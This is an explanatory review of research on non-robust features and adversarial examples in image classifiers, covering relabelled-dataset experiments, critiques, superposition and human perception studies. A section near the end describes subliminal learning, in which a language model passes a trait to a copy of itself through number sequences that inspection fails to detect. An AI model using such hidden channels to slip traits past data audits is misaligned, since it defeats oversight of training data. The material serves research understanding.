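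Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, when the weak signals are slightly stronger, adversarial training gives a simple linear classifier 95% accuracy with or without the attack, the same as using the visible number alone. In exchange for this robustness, the classifier loses nearly five points of accuracy on unattacked inputs.

### Why a word has nothing to pick out

Suppose an auditor asks which of the 10,001 numbers the accurate classifier depends on. Removing any one weak number has no noticeable effect, and even if a random half of them are removed, the average of the rest is right 98.3% of the time. An auditor who studied one weak number alone would need about 7,000 examples to reliably distinguish its 51.2% accuracy from chance. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found a similar problem with real photographs, where scoring frequencies one at a time missed most of the shortcut for the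 ox class.

A word usually refers to something people can notice on its own, like a horn or a patch of grass. Each weak number is far too faint for people to notice alone, and a list of all 10,000 would be no better a description than a list of pixels.

However, some signals that are spread over a whole picture do have names. Brightness is an average over thousands of pixels, and people have the word "dark" because they see the combined effect at a glance. In the toy model, the combined effect is much fainter. The class averages differ by only 0.06, while the individual numbers typically vary by about 1, so a person would probably see no difference between two examples. A real network can also give each pixel its own positive or negative weight, which produces a pattern that people have had no reason to name.

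The toy model shows that this can happen, but not that it happens in photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives a good reason for caution, because it shows that a classifier in a similar artificial problem could reach perfect accuracy even after an attacker had altered the training data so heavily that almost all of it was effectively mislabelled. This result does not occur with CIFAR-10 photographs. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the toy model's behaviour in real images by training a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored the weakest ones.

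### Rebuilding pictures from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues wanted to separate robust and non-robust features in photographs. Nobody has a list of these features, so the researchers could not edit them directly. Instead, they used trained networks to control which features a new training set contained. They worked with CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, such as dog, bird and insect.

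The first set, the robustified set, keeps mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially. Let g(x) be the activity of its second-to-last layer for a picture x. The network's final decision depends only on these numbers, so they are the features it uses.
2. For each training picture x with label y, pick another training picture x₀ at random.
3. Change x₀ gradually until its numbers match those of x, that is, until the distance between g(x₀) and g(x) is as small as possible. This took 1,000 steps for each CIFAR-10 picture.
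4. Save the result with the label y.

The random choice of starting picture x₀ matters because anything in x₀ that the network does not use may survive into the finished picture. If x is a ship, x₀ might be a frog, and the starting picture for the next ship might be a horse or a truck. The leftovers therefore have no consistent link with the label "ship" and do not help a new network predict it.

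The second set, the non-robust set, comes from the same procedure with an ordinarily trained network in step 1. Its pictures mostly look like their starting pictures, so a person would see a frog labelled "ship". In both cases, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network in the ordinary way and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Perturbations of length 0.25 | Perturbations of length 0.5 |
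| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original set | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original set | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robustified set withstood small perturbations far better than the ordinary network, even though its training included no attacks. Changing the data was enough to make ordinary training produce a partly robust network. Training a network with a different design gave the same results, so the altered pictures did not simply encode the weights of the network used to make them.

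The protection was incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues found that, under attack, the network's accuracy was 77.3% on its own training pictures, 62.5% on new robustified pictures and 48.3% on ordinary test pictures. The first drop therefore comes from ordinary overfitting, and the second from the difference between robustified pictures and real ones.

When the procedure was repeated starting from random noise, the robustified pictures looked like the originals, so the adversarially trained network's features were enough to redraw something recognisable. The ordinary network's pictures did not resemble the originals, but a network trained on them still recognised 45.6% of real test photographs, against 10% for guessing.

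### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The rebuilt pictures can differ a good deal from any photograph. For a stricter test, Ilyas and colleagues made two more sets by barely altering the pictures and giving them new labels:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class t. In the random version, t is any of the classes with equal probability. In the deterministic version, t is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
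3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network classify the picture as t, with a perturbation of length at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 or 3 for Restricted ImageNet.
4. Save the altered picture with the label t.
5. Train a new network on these pictures, then test it on unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

The perturbation for Restricted ImageNet is larger overall, but the pictures have many more pixels. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, it changes each color value by only about 2 brightness levels. A person looking through either set would see normal photographs with wrong labels.

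| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, a picture labelled "deer" is equally likely to show a cat, a ship or anything else. The visible content is therefore useless, or nearly useless, for predicting the label, so the new network has to learn from the perturbations. It still classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. If the perturbations were just noise that happened to confuse the first network, the new one would have learned nothing about real deer.

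However, a perturbation may very slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and a network could learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this can produce a small amount of accuracy. Their own control experiment also suggests this. They rebuilt the random set with an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under small perturbations. A new network trained on this version scored 25.2%, well below 63.3% but above chance.

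The deterministic version closes the loophole by making the visible content misleading. Every picture labelled "deer" now shows a cat, so a network that learned the shape of a cat would do perfectly in training, but would call every cat in the test photographs a deer and score close to zero. Slightly strengthened deer features could hardly compete with a complete picture of a cat. The control confirms this, since the deterministic set built with the adversarially trained network gave a score of only 5.8%. The 43.7% from the ordinary version must come from a signal strong enough to compete with visible content that predicts the training labels perfectly.

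Ilyas and colleagues also counted how often each network gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat:

| Network that made the deterministic set | Correct label | Shifted label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

An unaltered photograph of a cat gives these networks conflicting cues. In their training data, its shape is associated with the label "deer" but its non-robust features are associated with "cat". The network in the first row followed the non-robust features more than twice as often as the shape. About 40% of its answers matched neither, so the conflict evidently also disrupted its classification considerably.

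*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a variation in which researchers relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures in a similar way, then removed every photograph of a cat from the training set. The new network could still recognise cats, because it had learned the label "cat" from altered pictures of something else. It failed on frogs, because only the cat photographs had been labelled "frog", and removing them had removed that label from the training data. The network tended to call frogs trucks, which was the label that the frog photographs had in training. It had therefore learned from visible content too, and relied on it when no training label matched the non-robust features.

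The 64.4% score on Restricted ImageNet needs careful interpretation because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in this collection. If the test pictures kept those proportions, a program that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. But the deterministic set labelled every dog image as something else, so training on it would not teach a network to answer "dog" by default. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret because the ten classes are equally common. It was also confirmed on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, where networks trained on the two relabelled sets scored 55% and 44%.

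### Do ordinary networks use these features?

The relabelled sets show that non-robust features are enough for fairly good accuracy, and that a network can learn them even when visible features compete. They do not directly show what a network does after training on correctly labelled photographs, where both kinds of feature indicate the same label.

Two findings make a strong case that ordinary networks use non-robust features. First, a small adversarial perturbation changes an ordinary network's answer while leaving the visible content alone, so the answer also depends on something else. Second, the experiments with relabelled sets show that, for at least a large share of the perturbations, this something else is a real signal of the class. These findings do not show how often the networks would have given the same answer without non-robust features.

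Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the deterministic set made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this set were the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial perturbations when trained on ordinary data instead. This fits the idea that networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations because they have learned the same features. But it is only a correlation across five designs, and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that researchers still do not agree on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples.

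### The claim about explanations

Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, "we cannot expect to have model explanations that are both human-meaningful ...". An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network really does. Suppose a network recognises a cat partly by its ears and partly by a faint pattern across the picture. A heatmap that highlights only the ears is easy to read but incomplete, and adding the pattern would make it accurate but might make it look like noise. They warn that methods designed to produce tidy explanations can hide features that the network uses, and conclude that anyone who wants readable explanations has to change how the network learns.

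The experiments support the premise that networks learn predictive features which people do not see, but they did not test whether people can understand those features. Nobody tried to describe one, or to learn to recognise one using magnified images. In their abstract, Ilyas and colleagues call the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but they inferred this incomprehensibility from how the features respond to small changes.

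Compression traces suggest that the inference does not always hold. People can understand that Grommelt and colleagues' detectors responded to compression without being able to see a JPEG trace. The explanation is meaningful because the trace has a simple cause, even if its appearance means nothing to people. Some non-robust features may also have simple causes, and an auditor who found such a cause could report it in one sentence. Others may have no simple cause, like the average in the toy model.

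There is some evidence that suppressing non-robust features makes explanations easier to read. Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels that most affected a network's loss matched the visible objects much better after adversarial training. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) reports a similar change in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches. Ordinary training gave sparse attention maps that looked much alike, while adversarial training gave maps that picked out different parts and objects. These comparisons fit the claim, but they only show that one kind of explanation became clearer for a different network, so a readable explanation of the original network may still exist.

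A person's captions for the random-target set would accurately describe cats, ships and frogs, but they would be almost useless for predicting the assigned labels. A program that searched those captions for what distinguished the pictures labelled "deer" would find practically nothing, yet a network trained on the same pictures learned to recognise most of the real test photographs. A captioning program might do a little better than a person, since perturbations made for one network often affect others, but it would be more likely to write "deer" by mistake than to describe the pattern.

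### Repeats and newer networks

These were results from 2019 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated all four constructions on CIFAR-10 with the same design. The table compares accuracy on unaltered test pictures:

| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% |
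| Robustified | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Non-robust | 87.7% | 81.5% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 33.4% |

The main finding held up, though the deterministic score was ten points lower. Different training settings may explain the lower score, since Ilyas and colleagues searched over several settings for each set.

The robustified set gave less protection against stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues allowed each number in a picture to change by up to 8 brightness levels, a network trained on the robustified set scored 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Such a perturbation can have a length of 1.7, about seven times the 0.25 at which Ilyas and colleagues measured 48.2%. At 3 levels, or a length of up to 0.65, the network trained on the robustified set scored 42.2% and an ordinary network scored 3.7%.

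The random-target experiment also works on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran it on five collections of small pictures, using WideResNet, another convolutional design. The new networks beat chance on all five. They scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. These figures weight every class equally, so a network could not score well just by predicting common diagnoses.

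Mouton and colleagues also tested how well the features worked under blur, noise, compression and changes in contrast. On altered tissue slides, an ordinary network scored 24.9% and an adversarially trained one 45.8%. The adversarially trained network did better in four of the five collections. A non-robust feature may therefore predict the disease well in images like those in the training set, yet be spurious at a hospital whose images are noisier or more compressed.

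The evidence on vision transformers is less direct. Mouton and colleagues expect them to behave similarly but say this "remains to be verified". Vision transformers are vulnerable to attack. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), a small one that scored above 98% on CIFAR-10 fell to a few percent under perturbations of 4 to 8 brightness levels. This shows that tiny changes to an image can change the model's answers, but not that those changes contain a signal another network could learn from.

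*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that vision transformers learn features with less high-frequency information than those of convolutional networks, which helped them resist attacks. They may therefore learn a somewhat different set of non-robust features. Pre-training on more data did not improve their resistance unless it included adversarial training, so more photographs alone probably won't remove the problem.

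*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) also reports that vision transformers rely heavily on "non-robust features", but uses the term differently. The study transformed images patch by patch until people could no longer recognize what the images showed, and found that the networks still used features that survived the transformation. These features withstand a large visible change, whereas the ones that Ilyas and colleagues studied reverse after a tiny invisible one. Repeating the relabelling experiment with a vision transformer would test directly for the second kind, and would only require changing the network in the first and last steps.

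## Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the training method

Ilyas and colleagues explain their results by saying that photographs of each class share faint patterns, which ordinary training picks up because they help predict the label. Other researchers have suggested that the patterns come largely from the networks or from the way people train them.

Whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the training method affects whether an auditor has anything to describe. If photographs of cats share a faint pattern because of how fur reflects light, many different networks should learn it, and researchers could study it without reference to any of them. They might eventually find its cause and name it, as they did with JPEG compression. But if the pattern arises from how one network happened to develop, the only full description of it may be the millions of numbers inside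 that network. Naming it would be of little use, because the next network would have different patterns.

### Visible features that leak into the perturbations

One doubt about the relabelled training sets was that the perturbations might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy this could explain on CIFAR-10. He adversarially trained a linear classifier to get ten features, one per class, each a weighted sum of pixel values. Because these features are so simple, he could calculate exactly how far a perturbation can move them and be certain that they were robust.

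Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only these ten features. With random targets, it scored 23.5% on ordinary test photographs, where guessing gives 10%, so some robust signal had leaked in. He compares this with an accuracy of 88%, which appears to be the result for Restricted ImageNet. The network trained on the random-target version of CIFAR-10 scored 63.3%, and on that figure the ten features account for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance:

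(23.5 − 10) / (63.3 − 10) ≈ 25%

The true share could be larger, because an adversarially trained deep network would supply better robust features than ten weighted sums.

With deterministic targets, where every cat gets the label "deer", the same test gave 6.8%, worse than guessing. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues explain the difference with a small example. Suppose a visible feature f is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by at most 0.1. Let t be the assigned label, also 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". If the labels are random, the average of f × t is 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it, so a network can learn a little about real cats from the visible feature. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so the visible feature still strongly indicates the wrong answer.

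Goh agrees that the deterministic result is more reliable, and thinks it plausible that non-robust features produce most of its 43.7% accuracy. His result is a good reason to quote that figure, and not the 63.3%, as evidence for invisible features.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no useful signal at all. His attack pushes a network f towards a wrong answer t for a picture x, but also requires ten other networks, which had the same design but started training from different random numbers, to keep giving the correct answer y. It therefore minimises

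L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks fᵢ

He then repeated the deterministic-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack, using perturbations of length up to 2.5:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success against the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy after training on the perturbed pictures, correct labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
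| Accuracy after training on the perturbed pictures, shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Both attacks almost always fooled the original network. But Nakkiran's perturbations hardly ever fooled a new network, even though it was not among the ten, and a network trained on the perturbed images simply learned to match their visible content to the shifted labels. The perturbations evidently exploited quirks of the original network.

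Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial perturbation contains a useful feature. As long as some do, fixing the quirks behind the others won't make networks robust. They also pointed out that networks learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. The two results are compatible, so an auditor who finds that a tiny change fools a classifier can't yet conclude that the classifier relies on a hidden feature of the data. Trying the same change on a few newly trained networks would be an easy way to find out more.

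Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Overall brightness separates the two classes, and no small perturbation can change it much. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, could then reverse nearly all the network's answers on test pictures. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from memorising the roughly 1,000 wrong labels.

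Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. A function might equal brightness on every picture the dataset could contain but have the opposite sign on pictures just outside that range. It would meet the definition, because it predicts the labels as well as brightness does and a small perturbation can reverse it. But it is hard to see how the pictures contain this feature and not just brightness. He concludes that every dataset has non-robust features by this definition, which makes the definition useless for deciding whether a feature belongs to the data. Deciding that requires looking at which features networks learn, and under what conditions.

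### Other ways of training

A network's design and its starting numbers are not the only things that can vary. All the networks so far learned from labels, and perhaps that is what makes them pick up these patterns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many methods of training. They followed Ilyas and colleagues in making robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection, and trained models on these sets in four ways:

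- Supervised learning, where the model learns to predict the labels.
- SimCLR, a contrastive method, where the model learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one picture.
- MAE, where the model learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture.
- DDPM, a diffusion method, where the model learns to remove noise from a picture.

The last three methods don't use labels. To test them, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activity, this time with labels, and applied it to ordinary photographs. The results in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* are percentages of the accuracy that the same method reached after training on ordinary pictures:

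| Method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 88.0% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| SimCLR | 79.1% | 43.3% | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| MAE | 89.6% | 30.7% | 69.1% | 13.4% |
| DDPM | 83.1% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Robust features were useful to all four methods, while non-robust features were much less useful to methods that train without labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which help only with the kind of training that produced them.

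"Nearly useless" fairly describes the Tiny-ImageNet results but is too strong for CIFAR-10. In another of their tests, a contrastive model scored 78.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. If the SimCLR model here did about as well, 43.3% of that score is an accuracy of about 34%, more than three times the accuracy of random guessing.

The drop may also have a simpler explanation. A picture in the non-robust set might look like a frog but have the label "ship". If a method doesn't use the label, nothing in the training favors the faint ship signal over the plainly visible frog, and success at filling in hidden patches or removing noise depends mostly on getting the frog right. SimCLR also alters its training pictures heavily, and Ramos and colleagues found that training with such alterations makes an encoder retain less information about compression and sharpening. So a pattern could belong to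 the photographs and still be lost in this test because it is faint.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from the three self-supervised methods and built them into pictures that started as random noise, which removes the frog. They then trained all four kinds of model on the results, with these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Source of the features | Supervised | SimCLR | MAE | DDPM |
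| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimCLR | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| MAE | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| DDPM | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method did best with its own features, and supervised learning got little from any of them. This is better evidence that the training method matters, though MAE's features were almost as useful to SimCLR as to MAE.

Adversarial perturbations also transferred well between three designs of supervised network but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Some of this gap came from the choice of attack objective. Perturbations designed to attack the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Those designed to move the model's internal representation as far as possible from that of the original picture lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction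 between methods "is not absolute".

They also tested whether removing non-robust features from the data is enough to make a model robust. Models trained with the three self-supervised methods on robustified CIFAR-10 pictures got at most 2.7% right under a strong attack that changed each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels. Vulnerability therefore can't come only from the non-robust features that the rebuilding procedure removes.

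These experiments suggest that non-robust features depend on both the data and the training method. The photographs contain many faint signals, and the method determines which ones a model learns. If so, auditors of supervised classifiers should still look for these features, even though an MAE model would have ignored them, because different supervised networks tend to share them.

### Why a network can learn from perturbations alone

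Two theoretical studies help to explain where the signal in a perturbation comes from. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, considered a network with one hidden layer and two classes, such as cows (y = 1) and camels (y = −1). They assumed that the training pictures are nearly orthogonal, so that multiplying any two of them pixel by pixel and adding up the results gives almost zero. After long training, such a network classifies a picture z by the sign of

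F(z) = Σ λₖ yₖ (xₖ · z)

where xₖ are the training pictures, yₖ their labels, and λₖ positive weights. It adds up how much z resembles each cow and subtracts how much it resembles each camel.

The perturbation that raises F fastest is a multiple of Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ, the weighted sum of all the cow pictures minus the weighted sum of all the camel pictures. It can therefore look like noise and still summarise the whole training set. If u is this pattern scaled to length one, an attack of size ε towards label t adds εtu to a picture. Suppose a simple linear classifier is then trained only on the perturbations and their target labels, without the pictures. Perturbations labelled "cow" are εu and those labelled "camel" are −εu, so the classifier learns to use u and gives the same answers as the first network.

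If the pictures stay in, as they did in the original experiment, their wrong labels also affect the second network. With random targets, these effects mostly cancel. For a test picture that weakly resembles many training pictures, the perturbations contribute on the order of d/√N and the mislabelled pictures at most on the order of d/N, where d is the number of pixel values and N the number of training pictures. Using a hundred times as many pictures therefore makes the perturbations' contribution about ten times as large relative to that of the mislabelled pictures. The argument can fail for a test picture that closely resembles a few training pictures, because their wrong labels may then dominate. The proofs also cover perturbations of only a few pixels, and perturbations added to random noise, which contains no useful clues of its own.

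Real photographs are not nearly orthogonal. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the assumption that they are, but requires a very wide network. Here too, a perturbation is approximately a weighted sum of training pictures, with more weight on those similar to the picture under attack. The second network agrees with the first on pictures far enough from both networks' decision boundaries, if the main terms of the two networks have the same sign.

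The proof helps explain the original experiment, but it doesn't settle whether the features belong to the data. It doesn't require the labels to mean anything, and one of the datasets used to check it paired random numbers with random labels. That dataset contains nothing to learn about the world, yet the perturbations still pass on what the first network learned to the second. Agreement between the two networks is therefore not enough to show that photographs contain a real signal. The evidence for that is the second network's accuracy on new photographs.

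The studies also don't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. If most cows stand on green grass and most camels on yellow sand, the pattern u will contain some green and yellow, which is the kind of leak Goh measured. Because the networks are so shallow, the features are simple sums of pictures. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks, and attacks on them, probably use higher-level features that the theory doesn't cover.

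### Interference between features that share space

Another explanation starts with how a network stores what it has learned. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 numbers in its second-to-last layer. In those numbers, each feature corresponds to a direction, and 512 numbers have room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. When it reads out feature j, it gets

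readout = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the activity of feature j, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum covers all the other features. The sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary photographs, because most features are inactive in any one picture.

Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 400 others by 0.1 each. An attacker who raises each of the 400 by 0.025 adds 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the "cat" readout. The total length of this change is 0.025 × √400 = 0.5. A change of the same length to the "cat" feature itself would add only 0.5. The 400 features may have nothing to do with cats, so the perturbation looks like noise.

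Gorton and Lewis tested this account in small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 numbers. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature is active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in an adversarially trained one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability to perturbations a tenth as large as the average input more than tripled as superposition formed.

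Nobody can yet control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could run only half of the test on ResNet-18. They found that sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, worked better on adversarially trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues would lead to a similar result. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, fewer features share the same space, so superposition falls.

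Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, connect the account to the data. In an artificial task with up to 90 classes and a third as many numbers to store them in, they calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between class directions. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to this attack, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations score about 0. How the directions were arranged depended on which inputs often occurred together. As the arrangements in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

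Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted pattern in vision transformers trained on photographs. Most of these models had a deliberately narrow layer before the final decision, and the match between attacks and interference was stronger where that layer was narrower. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that this part of the evidence is a correlation, and that the attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition is the cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and that it complements the other explanations.

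If they are right, a perturbation towards "cat" may be a mixture of many real features rather than a single faint feature of cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is also why networks can learn from relabelled pictures, since the mixture is made of useful parts. An auditor might name some of the parts, such as fur or wheels. But explaining why the network classifies this particular mixture as "cat" would require a map of how its features overlap, which nobody could produce by describing the picture.

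### Artefacts that still predict

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that a pattern can depend on the network and still be worth knowing about. He suggested that non-robust features may be processing artefacts, which arise from the interaction between real regularities in the data and how a network handles them. Such artefacts can support good predictions, so scientists would need a theory of which ones to trust.

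A lens flare is an artefact. Light reflecting inside the lens produces a bright disc that isn't in the scene. Someone who understands lenses can use the disc to work out where the sun was, but they could not do so by studying the sun alone or the camera alone. A non-robust feature might be similar, in which case people could name it only once they understood how it arises.

Calling a feature an artefact doesn't tell an engineer whether it is spurious, since that still depends on where the classifier will be used.

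### What people can sense

If people respond to adversarial patterns at all, the patterns can't be purely a quirk of one network. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess how a machine had labelled pictures that look meaningless or misleading. In the first of eight experiments, each participant saw 48 pictures generated by computer to fool a network, and chose between the network's label and one picked at random from the other pictures' labels. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

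Many of these pictures shared visible shapes or textures with the class, such as the stitching of a baseball, so a person could often find a reason for the network's answer. The result shows that people can interpret some of what fools a network, but it provides little evidence about signals too faint to see, because the pictures were not photographs with invisible changes.

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) tested small perturbations more directly in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of a vase of flowers, with perturbations aimed at different classes. They had unlimited time to answer a question such as which version looked more like a cat. People chose the version with the "cat" perturbation more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 of 255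 levels. The effect was small and took many answers to detect. The researchers attribute it to complex statistics of natural images that both people and networks respond to. This explanation favours the view that at least some of these patterns belong to the data.

Neither study shows that people could describe the patterns in a caption, because participants only had to choose from the answers they were given. A slight preference that appears over thousands of forced choices would not lead anyone to write "faintly cat-like" in a caption of a vase. But an auditor could use such experiments to distinguish features that people cannot perceive at all from those that are too weak for people to mention.

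### A related case in text

Language models provide an example of a signal that depends almost entirely on the model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

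Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data by prompting language models to classify the data, and by showing a model many examples in its prompt. Neither method detected the trait reliably. A model trained on the data did pick up the trait, but mostly when it had the same starting point as the model that generated the data. Sequences from one family of models usually had no such effect on another. The researchers also proved that if two models start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs can't move the second model away from the first, whatever the outputs are about.

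The same effect occurred in a small image classifier. The first network learned to recognise handwritten digits. The second started with the same weights and trained only on images of random noise, where it learned to copy some extra outputs of the first network that had no assigned meaning. It then recognised more than half of real digits correctly, though its training included no digits or labels. The effect disappeared when the two networks started with different weights.

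The two cases are similar for an auditor who reads captions, because inspecting the data in words can miss something that a model trained on the same data picks up. But the signal has a different source. The number sequences contain no facts about owls, and the second model picks up the trait because it is built like the first. Most ordinary adversarial perturbations, by contrast, also fool networks that started from different random numbers, and often ones with a different design. In this respect, the owl signal is closer to Nakkiran's perturbations, which worked on one network but gave new ones no information about the photographs.

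## How much accuracy depends on non-robust features

Experiments on non-robust features measure different things, so no single percentage from them gives the share of a classifier's accuracy that comes from features people can't see. Some measure how well the features work alone, some how much accuracy a network loses without them, and some which signal a network learns when more than one is available. On CIFAR-10 alone, the figures range from about 5% to about 90%.

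### Accuracy from non-robust features alone

The relabelled training sets test sufficiency, because only tiny perturbations link their pictures to the right classes. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the retained shares are

R (random targets) = (63.3 − 10) / (95.3 − 10) ≈ 62%

R (deterministic targets) = (43.7 − 10) / (95.3 − 10) ≈ 40%

The repeat by Crawford and colleagues gives 62% and 28%.

The 62% is probably too high, because some visible signal leaked into the random-target set. Goh's robust features could account for a quarter of it, and subtracting that would leave 47%. This correction is crude because the network may also have recognised many of the same pictures from non-robust features.

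The 40% figure is more likely to be too low, because misleading visible content in the deterministic set drew some of the network's answers towards the shifted label. Both figures also cover only features that one ResNet-50 had learned and that a perturbation of length 0.5 could change. A reasonable estimate is that these features alone can provide roughly half of the accuracy above chance.

The shares look higher on Restricted ImageNet, but they depend on which guessing strategy is used as the baseline. Picking one of the nine labels at random is right 11% of the time, while always answering "dog" could be right 58% of the time.

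| Training set | Retained share, 11% baseline | Retained share, 58% baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random targets | 90% | 77% |
| Deterministic targets | 62% | 16% |

The 58% baseline is too strict, because a network trained on the deterministic set would not learn to answer "dog" by default. Nor would one trained on the random set, where all nine labels are equally common. But the 11% baseline may be too generous, since a network that recognised dogs well and everything else badly could still score over 50%. Without separate results for each class, the CIFAR-10 figures are safer to rely on.

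### Accuracy without them

Adversarial training gives a rough test of whether a network needs non-robust features, since it discourages the network from using features that small perturbations can reverse. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 95.25% to 90.83%. This preserved about 95% of the original accuracy, but the number of mistakes nearly doubled, from 475 to 917 in 10,000 pictures.

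The 95% for robust features and the 40% for non-robust ones add up to 135%. So, as with the blurred photographs earlier, about a third of the accuracy above chance must be available from either kind alone.

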